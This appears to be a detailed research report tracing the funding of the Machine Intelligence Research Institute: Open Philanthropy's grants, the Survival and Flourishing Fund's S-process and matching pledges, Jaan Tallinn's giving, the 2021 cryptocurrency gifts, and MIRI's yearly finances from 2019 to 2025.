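Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists the 2020 grant as $6,243,750, which is $1,460,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. MIRI said in its April announcement that about $6.24M would come from Open Philanthropy's main funders and $1.46M, which matches the difference, from a new partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Delo had agreed to give Open Philanthropy roughly $5M a year at first, for work meant to benefit people in the distant future.

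Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with Delo after he faced legal charges. MIRI added a note to its announcement saying that the grant was the same size but that other funders had provided the money. Open Philanthropy said that it had never received any money from Delo, and that Moskovitz and Tuna had paid for all the grants it had expected him to help fund. The whole $7.7M therefore came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

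Good Ventures may never have updated its entry, or Moskovitz and Tuna may have paid the remaining $1.46M through a different body. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, Good Ventures pays for grants most often, but two organisations affiliated with Open Philanthropy and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that donors can direct) also pay for them. Good Ventures lists the 2019 grant in full, so the gap seems to be specific to 2020. Anyone who counts the couple's support from Good Ventures' list alone will miss the $1.46M.

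### How much Open Philanthropy gave in total

| Awarded | General support | Period | Average per year | Who set the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 | Staff |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 | Staff |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 | Committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 | Committee |
| **Total** | **$14,606,250** | | | |

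The committee set the size of grants that made up about 71% of this total. The grant that followed the detailed 2016 review made up only about 3%. That review is still the fullest public account of what Open Philanthropy thought of MIRI, but most of the money came later, through a process that produced no published assessment of MIRI's research.

MIRI credits Open Philanthropy with $15,925,143 on its list of donors, which is $1,318,893 more than the total of these four grants. Part of the difference is a $150,000 grant that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in 2018 to support programmers and other technical people while they retrained for work on AI risk, usually for three to six months. The remaining $1,168,893 is unexplained.

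Pass-through grants could account for much of the rest. Open Philanthropy has funded AI Impacts, which MIRI hosts, and MIRI may have counted that money in Open Philanthropy's total. MIRI's totals also include "matching funds leveraged", which is money a third party added because of someone's donation. MIRI has not published a breakdown, so both explanations are guesses. Delo's promised share cannot explain the difference, because the four grants already include it. The figure cannot include Moskovitz's $10M gift of 2026 either, because that gift and the four grants add up to more than $24M.

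For MIRI's own work, $14.6M is the safer figure. The larger one probably includes some money that MIRI could not spend as it liked.

### When did the support end?

Open Philanthropy made its last large award to MIRI in February 2020. The award was for two years, and MIRI counted it towards its budgets for both 2020 and 2021, the two years in which it could expect the most from Open Philanthropy. The funding decisions therefore ended around 2020, but MIRI would first have had to do without the money at about the beginning of 2022.

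MIRI still lists Open Philanthropy as a recent contributor, but in the April 2026 list this means only that a donor gave at least $500 in the previous five years. A payment from the 2020 grant in the second half of 2021 would be enough, as would a small grant for a hosted project.

### Why was there no renewal?

Neither Open Philanthropy nor MIRI appears to have said publicly why the grants stopped, and there seems to be no public record of whether MIRI asked for another. Open Philanthropy's staff had written that they would probably renew their first grant, but they did not say this about the last one. Several documented events around the same time could explain why no grant followed, though their effect on the decision is inferred.

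MIRI may not have needed more money from Open Philanthropy. In 2021, while the last grant was still running, it received about $20M from two cryptocurrency gifts. It spent $5.4M in 2022, and at that rate the gifts alone would have lasted more than three and a half years. With that much in hand, MIRI would have had little reason to apply for another grant, and would have been a weak candidate for any funder that considered how much more money each applicant could use.

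This is the most convincing explanation for 2022 and 2023. It is less convincing for 2025, when MIRI asked the public for $6M. It got $1.8M in direct donations, all from individual supporters, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

Open Philanthropy also discontinued the committee at a bad time for MIRI, in February 2022, two years to the month after the last award. MIRI had written in 2019 that Open Philanthropy planned to use the committee to decide the size of any future grants. Open Philanthropy gave the committee's work to two teams. One worked on "capacity building" for global catastrophic risks, which largely means getting more capable people to work on them. The other worked on effective altruism in global health and wellbeing.

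The reorganisation probably made it easier for MIRI's funding to lapse, without being enough to end it. The people who had voted for $7.7M no longer had a vote, and a private mathematical research group was not an obvious fit for either new team. But Open Philanthropy replaced the committee without cancelling the grants it had been making, so a team that wanted to keep funding MIRI could presumably have done so. Nobody has confirmed that MIRI lost out because of the change.

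Open Philanthropy's long-standing doubts about the research may have counted for more once the last grant had run out. MIRI's main project of 2020 and 2021 failed. In an EA Forum comment on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee described it as an ambitious research push that involved many people and a speculative idea. The employee still thought it had been the right bet but wrote that it had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". This is one employee's opinion from several years later, and there is no evidence of what Open Philanthropy knew about the project at the time.

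Open Philanthropy increased its support in 2017, 2019 and 2020 despite its doubts, so doubts alone cannot explain the decision. Its case for funding MIRI anyway was strongest when MIRI would do less without the grant. By 2022 other donors had paid for several years of MIRI's work, so another grant might have added little even if the research was as promising as before. A sceptical funder could easily have decided to wait, and I expect many funders without such doubts would have done the same.

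Good Ventures said in a 2024 statement that it had expanded its giving rapidly over the previous couple of years and added many new areas. It was therefore giving more in total during the years just after MIRI's grant ran out, which makes a shortage of money a poor explanation for why the grants stopped.

In the same statement, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which may be why the funding did not resume later. These areas made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one of its main fields, and it was not leaving any whole programme. Good Ventures said that working in so many areas had stretched it too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on work that its leaders believed in more strongly and had the time and energy to follow. It stressed that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision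 did not reflect the value of the work it was leaving.

Good Ventures did not say which areas it was abandoning or name MIRI. By 2024, some people in the effective altruism movement believed that MIRI could no longer get money through Open Philanthropy, but the statement does not show whether they were right. If MIRI's work was in one of the abandoned areas, Open Philanthropy staff who wanted to support it would have had to find another donor. The announcement came about two years after the last grant ran out, so it cannot explain why the funding first lapsed. MIRI's shift towards public communication in 2023 also came too late to explain the lapse.

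Moskovitz's gift in early 2026 makes it less likely that he had a lasting objection to MIRI. But he gave it about four years after the grant ran out, when MIRI was doing very different work, and his reasons for giving may have had little to do with why Open Philanthropy stopped funding MIRI.

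## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose, and what have it and Tallinn given MIRI?

Donors to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave MIRI $883,000 in general support in 2020, while Open Philanthropy was giving more than ever. They gave nothing in the six rounds from 2021 to 2023, although Open Philanthropy's money ran out at about the beginning of 2022. MIRI's largest SFF award came in 2025. Tallinn and SFF therefore do not appear to have taken Open Philanthropy's place. The sums vary this much partly because of how SFF chooses its grants.

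### How the S-process works

The "S" stands for simulation. The recommenders, who evaluate the applicants, don't vote on a list of grants. Each of them records how useful money would be to every applicant, and software then works out how each would spend a budget of their own. A round runs roughly as follows:

1. Tallinn picks the recommenders, partly at random, from people he thinks would do the job well. Six served in the second round of 2020 and twelve in 2025.
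2. The recommenders read the applications, talk to some of the applicants and declare any conflicts of interest. They can't direct money to an applicant with whom they have a conflict.
3. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good every further dollar would do. The curve usually starts high, because an organisation spends its first dollars on what matters most, and falls to zero where the recommender thinks more money would be useless.
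4. The recommenders meet several times, mainly to discuss the applicants they disagree about, and redraw their curves.
5. Each donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much of the donor's money each recommender directs.
6. The software gives every simulated recommender that budget. They take turns giving $1,000 to whichever applicant would gain most from it according to their own curves, given what it has already received. They can also leave money with the donor for later rounds.
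7. The donors look at the result and can change it.

The donors keep a lot of control. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), they can make grants the process did not recommend and talk to the recommenders outside the process as much as they like.

A curve describes the value of the next dollar, not the applicant's overall merit. A recommender who thinks MIRI is the best organisation in the round may still draw a low curve for it if it has two years' spending in the bank.

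The method also favours applicants that can plausibly use a lot of money. If a curve falls in a straight line to zero at $1M, the next dollar after $90,000 is worth 91% as much as the first dollar, compared with 10% if the curve reaches zero at $100,000.

### An invented example

Suppose two recommenders, Ada and Ben, each direct $100,000, and a theory institute and a policy group have applied. To keep the arithmetic short, they give in blocks of $50,000 instead of $1,000. The table shows how much each recommender values a dollar in each successive block an applicant receives.

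| Applicant | Recommender | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 | Fourth $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory institute | Ada | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Theory institute | Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy group | Ada | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Policy group | Ben | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Ada gives her first block to the institute, where she values it at 9, and Ben gives his to the policy group. Ada chooses the institute again for her second block, because a second block is worth 8 to her there and 5 at the policy group. Ben chooses the policy group again. Each applicant receives $100,000, although Ben thinks money for the institute is worthless.

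If the software instead averaged the two sets of curves first and let a single combined recommender spend the whole $200,000, the institute's first block would be worth (9 + 0) ÷ 2 = 4.5. The policy group's four blocks would be worth 8, 7, 6 and 5. Even its last block would be worth more than the institute's first, so the policy group would receive all the money.

Open Philanthropy's committee also used an average, but of the budgets its members proposed. If each allocated $200,000 alone, Ada would give the institute $150,000 and the policy group $50,000, while Ben would give the institute nothing. The institute would receive the average, $75,000. Both methods let one enthusiast win money for an unusual project, and in this case the S-process gives the institute more.

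Ada's enthusiasm helps the institute only as far as the donor trusts her. If the donor let Ada direct $50,000 and Ben $150,000, the institute would receive $50,000.

SFF intended this, explaining in its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) that it had designed the process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited to fund over those that all of them are excited to fund. The drawback is that one recommender can get money for a project that the others think is harmful. The others can't put a value below zero on their curves, so they can only try to talk that recommender out of it.

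In early rounds, any recommender could veto the group's endorsement of a grant. The donor could still make a vetoed grant, but SFF left it off the published list. By 2025, SFF was publishing disputed grants and marking them with an asterisk. MIRI's award that year has no asterisk.

### Speculation grants and matching pledges

SFF has added two features to the process since 2020. One is speculation grants. A round takes six to eight months, so in 2022 SFF and Tallinn gave about 20 volunteers a combined $4M for urgent grants, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025 about 40 people had roughly $20M to direct, all of it from Tallinn, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*.

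An applicant now needs a speculation grant to be sure that the recommenders will consider it in the next round. SFF deducts this grant from the amount they recommend. For example, an applicant that has already received $50,000 gets another $150,000 if the recommenders settle on $200,000, and keeps its $50,000 if they settle on less than $50,000.

Matching pledges, which a donor pays only as the applicant raises money elsewhere, began in 2025. The applicant chooses the deadline and the rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains, an applicant that asks for a pledge also does better in the simulation. The software first works out what the applicant would receive without matching, and then calculates a multiplier:

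multiplier = (expected value of the award plus the outside money credited to the pledge) ÷ (value of the award alone).

If the award alone is worth 100 and the outside money would add 30, the multiplier is 1.3. The software raises every recommender's curve for that applicant by 30% and reruns the simulation.

A matching donor's own gifts do not count towards the match, so Tallinn could not have released his pledge to MIRI by giving it more money himself. An outside donor's gift counts if it arrives between the announcement and the deadline, even if the donor had promised it earlier, so the pledge may not have prompted the gift.

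### What SFF's donors gave MIRI for its own work

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants, as it stood on 21 November 2026, includes this general support for MIRI:

| Round | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, first half | Jaan Tallinn | $280,000 |
| 2020, first half | Jed McCaleb | $40,000 |
| 2020, first half | SFF's own fund | $20,000 |
| 2020, second half | Jaan Tallinn | $543,000 |
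| 2021 to 2023, six rounds | – | None |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $54,000 |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,607,000, all as a matching pledge |
| 2026 | – | None listed |
| **Total** | | **$2,544,000** |

Nearly all of this was Tallinn's money. He gave $2,484,000 under his own name, and his donations had also supplied SFF's own fund. Only McCaleb's $40,000 clearly came from somebody else.

In SFF's first round of 2020, MIRI received the largest of Tallinn's grants, about 30% of the $920,000 listed under his name. In the second, he gave it $543,000 out of roughly $2.7M, and only the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, received more from him. MIRI's total from SFF's donors that year was still less than an eighth of what Open Philanthropy had awarded it in February.

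Excluding the 2025 pledge, SFF's donors gave MIRI $937,000 in general support over the whole period, all but $54,000 of it in 2020. SFF therefore did very little to replace Open Philanthropy's money in the first three years after it ran out.

The $54,000 would have paid for about three and a half days of MIRI's work in 2024. In the same round, Tallinn gave $586,000 to Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and $1,146,000 to the Center for AI Safety. But MIRI needed the money much less than a poorer organisation would have. MIRI (2024) expected to end that year with $16M in reserve, enough for just over two years, and told its supporters that it did not urgently need funds. So a recommender who admired MIRI could still reasonably have drawn a low curve for it.

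### Who wanted to fund MIRI in 2025?

The award of 2025 was about 30 times as large as that of 2024, and it came almost entirely from a small group of recommenders. SFF had divided the twelve into a Main Track of six and two specialised tracks of three, one on freedom and one on fairness. All of them could consider any eligible applicant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the amount that each track recommended for MIRI:

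| Recommenders | Amount for MIRI |
|---|---|
| Freedom Track (3 people) | $1,561,000 |
| Main Track (6 people) | $46,000 |
| Fairness Track (3 people) | $0 |
| Synthetic mean recommender | $0 |
| **Total** | **$1,607,000** |

The synthetic mean recommender is a simulated person whose curves are the average of everyone else's, like the combined recommender in the invented example. It gave MIRI nothing, while three people secured 97% of the award. Their support may partly explain why it gave nothing, because the more money MIRI received from the Freedom Track, the less the next dollar was worth on everyone's curves.

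The Freedom Track's recommenders were Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and someone who chose to be anonymous. SFF does not publish what each of them recommended, so one of them may have been responsible for most of the money. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is listed by MIRI as a past donor of $25,010. He may well have favored MIRI, but there is no direct evidence of how he assessed it. The Main Track's recommenders included MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares.

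SFF set up the Freedom Track to support uses of AI that strengthen human freedom and to avoid concentrations of power. MIRI's campaign to halt superintelligence doesn't obviously fit those aims, but SFF noted that recommenders had often crossed the boundaries between tracks. The award is therefore better evidence of which recommenders favored MIRI than of what purpose they thought its work served.

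A change of recommenders does not fully explain why MIRI did so much better than in 2024. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), Watson and Mowshowitz also served on the Freedom Track that year. This time, the track directed $13.99M, far more than the $2M to $4M SFF had expected. If it had stayed within that range, MIRI would presumably have received much less.

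MIRI also had a stronger case for more money because it wanted to hire and was spending down its reserves, which it expected to fall to $10M by the end of 2025. Asking for a pledge would have raised its curves further. It received the third-largest award of the round, after the AI Futures Project and the AI Policy Institute, and the largest matching pledge.

MIRI seems to have asked for all of its money as a pledge. Applicants name a baseline amount they want as an ordinary grant, and SFF turns only the money above that amount into a pledge. MIRI received no ordinary grant with its pledge, which suggests it set its baseline at zero. It also chose the earliest deadline available.

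SFF's announcement lists the award as a $215,000 speculation grant and a $1,392,000 pledge. Under SFF's usual rules, MIRI would have kept the speculation grant whether or not it raised money elsewhere. But SFF's later list marks the whole $1,607,000 as a pledge, and *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser* told donors that MIRI would receive the grant only if they matched it. SFF had probably made the speculation grant conditional too, since its announcement includes $0.88M in conditional speculation grants, without naming the recipients. Other donors gave enough that December for MIRI to collect the full sum.

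### Money that passed through MIRI to other projects

SFF's donors also made these pass-through grants for the two projects that MIRI hosts, AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program:

| Round | Project | Amount | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, fourth quarter | AI Impacts | $100,000 | SFF's own fund $70,000; Tallinn $30,000 |
| 2020, first half | AI Impacts | $60,000 | Tallinn $40,000; McCaleb $20,000 |
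| 2021, first half | AI Impacts | $303,000 | Tallinn $221,000; McCaleb $82,000 |
| 2022, second half | AI Impacts | $546,000 | Tallinn |
| 2023, second half | AI Impacts | $341,000 | Tallinn $179,000; Future of Life Institute $162,000 |
| 2024 | Eisenstat | $103,000 | Tallinn |
| 2025 | Eisenstat | $593,000 | Tallinn |
| 2026 | AI Impacts | $351,000 | Tallinn $112,000; Moskovitz $239,000 |
| 2026 | Eisenstat | $500,000 | Tallinn $65,000; Moskovitz $435,000 |

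These grants total $2,897,000, more than all the general support that SFF's donors have awarded MIRI. Some of the money went through a second host, Ashgro, which received half of the 2025 Eisenstat grant and an unstated share of the 2024 one. SFF's full list omits Tallinn's $30,000 for AI Impacts in 2019, which appears only in that round's announcement.

Between 2021 and 2023, just after Open Philanthropy's last award, SFF's donors gave $1,190,000 with MIRI as the receiving charity. All of it was for AI Impacts, and they gave nothing for MIRI's own work in those years. Counting these grants as general support would make it look as if SFF was giving MIRI about $400,000 a year.

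### Tallinn's gifts outside SFF

Tallinn seems to have given MIRI about $1M directly since late 2018, bringing his total on MIRI's list of donors to $1,631,447. MIRI does not give the dates, so he may have given much of that $1M in 2019 or 2020, when Open Philanthropy was still paying, or spread it over the lean years that followed.

SFF's list also covers some of Tallinn's giving outside the S-process. A separate Initiative Committee recommended more than $16M of his grants in 2024, including $4M for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and $1.72M for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. None of the committee's grants went to MIRI.

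The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative has given MIRI another $1,101,000, including $300,000 in the spring of 2020. Some of this may have been Tallinn's money, since the Initiative had also passed on his first donation to SFF. Tallinn also gave the Initiative itself $247,000 through SFF in the second half of 2020 and smaller grants later, but these came too late to have paid for the $300,000. There seems to be no public account of whose money the Initiative gave to MIRI, so it is safer to count the Initiative separately and treat its total as the most that Tallinn could have given through it.

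### Why MIRI's totals differ from SFF's list

MIRI credits SFF with $3,372,000 over its whole history. That is $828,000 more than the general support on SFF's list.

Pass-through grants are the most likely reason. Three of Tallinn's add up to exactly the missing amount, the ones for AI Impacts in 2022 and 2023 and for the Eisenstat Research Program in 2024:

$546,000 + $179,000 + $103,000 = $828,000.

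The exact match with Tallinn's hosted grants from three consecutive years is fairly good evidence that SFF's total contains money MIRI could not use for itself. But it could be a coincidence, since there are many ways to combine the grants. If it isn't one, MIRI must have left out the earlier money for AI Impacts, counted in full an Eisenstat grant that it shared with Ashgro, and credited SFF with McCaleb's $40,000 although McCaleb has his own line.

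MIRI probably credited Tallinn's $823,000 from the two rounds of 2020 to SFF, which would make the $1M or so that he added to his direct total after 2018 separate from those grants. MIRI might instead have recorded the $823,000 under his own name, because SFF described him as an independent funder at the time. That would account for most of the rise in his direct total, but it would leave $1,691,000 of SFF's total unexplained. Money for projects hosted by MIRI could not fill that gap, because Tallinn and SFF had given at most about $1.49M for them through MIRI by April 2026.

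Adding the two lines together avoids most of this problem. SFF and Tallinn gave $5,003,447 between them, or about $4.2M without the $828,000 that was probably for hosted projects. If all of the Initiative's money also came from Tallinn, the figure rises to about $5.3M. Open Philanthropy's $14.6M in general support is nearly three times as much.

### What Tallinn wants to fund

Tallinn could have afforded to give MIRI much more. In 2020 Tallinn (2020), in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, published a commitment for his giving up to 2024. He tied it to the price of ether, the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network. For 2024 he had promised 20,000 times the lowest price of one ether that year:

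20,000 × $2,100 = $42M.

*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that his donations funded $51M in grants that year, plus $2M for administration and software. MIRI's $54,000 was about a thousandth of the total.

When a commenter asked Tallinn why he, a European, spent so much in the United States, he replied that the country had more good options and that habit played a part. When he first became interested in AI safety, nearly everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from a few people in Oxford. That fits his early support for MIRI, but by 2024 he had far more organisations to choose from.

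He also wants the organisations he supports to depend on him less. In the same discussion he described an experiment, apparently the matching pledges, as a way to help applicants raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". SFF also says the pledges are meant to do this and to make recipients more independent. Their design suggests that Tallinn did not want MIRI to rely on him, since they paid nothing unless other people gave.

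The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) broadened its rounds for 2026 by adding separate ones on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, meaning technologies people could use to improve their own bodies and minds. Each had an expected budget of $2M to $4M from Tallinn, compared with $10M to $20M for the Main Track. Tallinn's priorities can affect a round at several points. For example, he or an SFF adviser chooses the people who approve speculation grants, and those people are supposed to weigh his priorities along with SFF's mission and their own judgement.

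In 2026 Tallinn gave $1,017,000 to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for pausing development of the most advanced AI, so he is evidently willing to fund campaigns against building superintelligence. MIRI's absence from that round is therefore unlikely to mean he objects to its present aim.

### Did MIRI apply between 2021 and 2023?

SFF publishes its awards but not the applications it receives, and MIRI does not appear to have said whether it applied in those years. Most of the indirect evidence suggests that it did not apply.

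MIRI wrote at the end of 2024 that it had not needed to raise money for some time. It credited the large gifts of 2020 and 2021, and said it had also reduced its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. SFF also requires a new application for each round, so an organisation that doesn't apply isn't considered.

Recommenders in the second round of 2021 distributed $9.6M between them, but each would have returned a substantial part of it, for lack of good uses, if they had controlled the whole sum. An applicant needed only one recommender to think that a grant was better than keeping the money. MIRI had received the second-largest of Tallinn's grants a year earlier, so it would be surprising if no recommender had wanted to give it anything.

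SFF kept recommending grants for AI Impacts with MIRI as the host, so it had not excluded MIRI. MIRI may still have applied for itself and received nothing. With so much in reserve, MIRI would have struggled to show that another $500,000 would change what it did, and the recommenders might have preferred applicants that would otherwise have to cut staff.

It is also possible, but less likely, that Tallinn gave MIRI money that SFF left off its list. The recommenders still had their veto at the end of 2020, and a grant they vetoed in the first half of 2021 might not appear. MIRI's list would probably include such a grant in Tallinn's direct total, which leaves room for about $1M at most since 2018.

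MIRI received no award in 2026, probably for a similar reason. By the time SFF's main round closed to applications on 22 April, MIRI had received $12.9M from Moskovitz and an anonymous donor, and its reserves had roughly tripled.

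## What paid for MIRI's work between 2021 and 2025?

MIRI paid for most of its work between 2021 and 2025 out of savings, most of which came from two cryptocurrency donors who gave it almost $20M in May 2021. Their gifts equal about 60% of the about $33.2M MIRI spent over the five years. The general support from SFF's donors that could have helped cover that spending equals about 2% of it.

### The two gifts of May 2021

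The larger gift came from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who had given MIRI $1.01M in 2017. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, the investor donated 3,001 MKR. These tokens let their holders vote on how to run MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829, twice the amount of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant.

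Vitalik Buterin, the inventor and a co-founder of Ethereum, surprised MIRI with 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159. He had already given it more than $1M in earlier years. The two gifts together came to:

$15,592,829 + $4,378,159 = $19,970,988.

The anonymous investor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5M of the larger gift each year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. MIRI announced no time limit on Buterin's gift.

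### Why the larger gift worked like a multi-year grant

In its newsletter, MIRI described the restricted gift as "like a multi-year grant". The gift supported MIRI's budget much as a grant of $2.5M a year for four years and $5.6M in the fifth would have. The $2.5M yearly allowance equalled between 36% and 47% of MIRI's spending in each of the first four years, and the final $5.6M equalled 73% of its spending in 2025.

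The gift was safer than most multi-year grants because MIRI already had the money. The investor could not cancel later instalments after losing interest or much of their wealth, and MIRI could invest whatever it was not yet allowed to spend. Open Philanthropy had made a new funding decision every year or two.

MIRI recorded the whole gift as income in 2021, at the tokens' value on the day they arrived, which was higher than the price it got for them. That value can be worked out from MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which separates ordinary gifts from "unusual grants", meaning large and unexpected ones. MIRI received $25,771,321 in gifts and grants in 2021, of which $5,307,865 was ordinary. Subtracting the ordinary gifts and Buterin's ether leaves the tokens:

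$25,771,321 − $5,307,865 − $4,378,159 = $16,085,297.

After four years at $2.5M a year, $6,085,297 should have remained. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) lists exactly that amount as the time-restricted balance at the end of 2024. The tokens had therefore lost $492,468 of their value by the time MIRI sold them, and the balance in the accounts exceeded the cash still set aside by the same amount.

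The yearly limit probably did not force MIRI to cut its work. At the end of 2024, MIRI still had $9.0M in unrestricted funds, less than in either of the previous two years but enough for more than a year. The limit may have discouraged faster growth, since MIRI could not, for example, have used the whole gift to double its staff in 2022.

### MIRI's finances year by year

The figures below for 2019 to 2024 come from MIRI's Form 990s, the returns that US charities file with the tax authorities every year. The news organisation ProPublica collects these in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The figures for 2025 come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed, and nearly all of them were cash and investments.

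| Year | Revenue | Gifts and grants within revenue | Spending | Net assets at year's end | Part still under the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.76M | $4.55M | $6.05M | $8.62M | – |
| 2020 | $7.84M | $7.63M | $7.72M | $9.56M | – |
| 2021 | $25.56M | $25.77M | $6.81M | $29.61M | $13.59M |
| 2022 | $1.91M | $1.60M | $5.33M | $23.76M | $11.09M |
| 2023 | $1.86M | $1.20M | $6.88M | $19.66M | $8.59M |
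| 2024 | $1.53M | $0.60M | $6.51M | $15.24M | $6.09M |
| 2025 | $4.58M | $2.29M | $7.66M | $12.37M | $0 |

Gifts exceed total revenue in 2021 because MIRI subtracted its loss on selling assets, mainly the tokens, from revenue. The 2025 revenue figure includes about $0.4M in gains on investments that MIRI had not yet sold, which Form 990 leaves out of revenue.

MIRI spent the most in 2020, when its team was largest, and the least in 2022, after scaling back. In late 2025, MIRI expected to spend about $7.1M that year, but it spent over half a million dollars more.

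Money MIRI already had at the end of 2021 paid for nearly two-thirds of its work over the next four years. MIRI spent $26.4M in that time, and its net assets fell by $17.2M.

MIRI received very little new money in the middle of this period. According to its *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024), donors gave about $280,000 in 2023 that MIRI could spend as it liked, enough to run it for roughly two weeks. They gave another $921,000 with restrictions, most or all of it probably for projects MIRI hosted. In 2024 MIRI received about $286,000 in unrestricted gifts and grants.

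MIRI was not trying hard to raise more money. It held no fundraiser from 2020 to 2024, and it spent only $22,430 on fundraising in 2024. Low donations in these years are therefore weak evidence that donors had lost interest in MIRI.

MIRI received more from its investments than from donors in both 2023 and 2024. It lost $2.1M on its investments in 2022, then made about $1.6M in 2023, $1.4M in 2024 and $1.8M in 2025. It had this much to invest largely because of the 2021 gifts.

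### What share did the 2021 gifts pay?

Adding up the table gives total spending for 2021 to 2025:

$6.81M + $5.33M + $6.88M + $6.51M + $7.66M ≈ $33.2M.

MIRI's published range of $5.4M to $7.7M a year gives only a rough minimum. Four years at $5.4M plus the forecast of $7.1M for 2025 would come to $28.7M, and the two gifts would equal about 70% of that. With the actual spending, the figure is:

$19.97M ÷ $33.18M ≈ 60%.

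This is the most the gifts could have paid for, because some of the $12.4M MIRI still had at the end of 2025 may have come from them. The table below shows all the money MIRI could draw on during the five years.

| Source | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets at the end of 2020 | $9,559,000 | 21% |
| The two gifts of May 2021 | $19,971,000 | 44% |
| Other gifts and grants in 2021 | $5,308,000 | 12% |
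| Gifts and grants, 2022 to 2025 | $5,685,000 | 12% |
| Investment returns and other income | $5,029,000 | 11% |
| **Total** | **$45,552,000** | |
| Spent by the end of 2025 | $33,182,000 | |
| Left at the end of 2025 | $12,370,000 | |

The figure for investment returns and other income is the amount needed to balance the accounts. It includes $378,000 from book sales and royalties in 2025, although MIRI noted that producing and promoting its book cost far more than the book earned.

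The 2021 gifts paid for 60% of MIRI's work if MIRI spent them before its other money, and for $7.6M, or 23%, if everything left at the end of 2025 came from them. Money in a bank account is interchangeable, so the fairest estimate is probably 44%, the gifts' share of all the money available.

MIRI had $19.66M at the end of 2023, slightly less than the two donors had given. Without their gifts, and with the same spending and other income, it would have run out of money at about that time. In practice, MIRI would have cut its spending or asked for donations much earlier, so the gifts may not have saved it from closing, but they let it go for years without doing either.

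### What share did SFF and Tallinn pay?

The only general support for MIRI from SFF rounds held after 2020 and before the 2025 pledge was the $54,000 of 2024. That equals less than a fifth of one percent of what MIRI spent from 2021 to 2025. Tallinn's $543,000 from the second half of 2020 may also have arrived in 2021, or still been in the bank then. Including it gives:

($54,000 + $543,000) ÷ $33,182,000 ≈ 1.8%.

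Even all the general support from SFF's donors in 2020 and 2024 comes to only $937,000, or 2.8%. The EA Forum entry on MIRI supports this low figure, putting SFF's total at nearly $900,000 as of July 2022, close to the $883,000 that SFF's donors gave in 2020 alone.

Open Philanthropy paid for more of MIRI's work in this period than SFF did. MIRI had budgeted $3.85M, half of Open Philanthropy's 2020 award, for 2021. That is about 12% of MIRI's spending over the five years and more than six times SFF's $597,000.

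SFF's 2025 pledge seems to have arrived too late to change this much. MIRI's fundraiser that December raised about $3.4M, including the pledge, but MIRI's accounts for all of 2025 include only $1.94M in unrestricted gifts and grants. At least $1.4M of the proceeds must therefore belong to 2026. The most likely explanation is that MIRI recorded most or all of the pledge that year.

MIRI's spending also includes money for the projects it hosts. SFF's donors gave up to about $1.6M for these projects through MIRI between 2021 and 2025. If that amount is excluded, the 2021 gifts' maximum share of MIRI's spending rises to about 63%, and SFF's share stays at about 2%.

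### How far could missing records change the result?

The largest known gap is when Tallinn made his direct gifts, which seem to total about $1M since late 2018. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* helps date them, because it appears to rank the largest donors by total given. In the version that MIRI posted in about late 2024, Tallinn ranked below the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, whose total is now $1,101,000. By 2026 he had risen above both the Initiative and the Thiel Foundation.

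If both rankings were accurate when MIRI posted them, Tallinn's direct total grew by at least $530,000 between the two postings. Much of his direct giving may have come in 2025 or early 2026, too late to support MIRI through the years when it raised almost nothing. But MIRI may instead have corrected an old total or reattributed an SFF grant to him. The ranking is also incomplete, since it omits SFF, which gave well over the $500,000 minimum.

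A deliberately high estimate can include all of this uncertain money. It assumes that Tallinn gave the whole $1M between 2021 and 2025, and that he was the source of everything the Initiative gave MIRI apart from its $300,000 grant of 2020:

$597,000 + $1,000,000 + $801,000 = $2,398,000.

That is about 7% of MIRI's spending. Adding the entire 2025 pledge, most of which probably arrived after the period ended, would raise the share to 12%.

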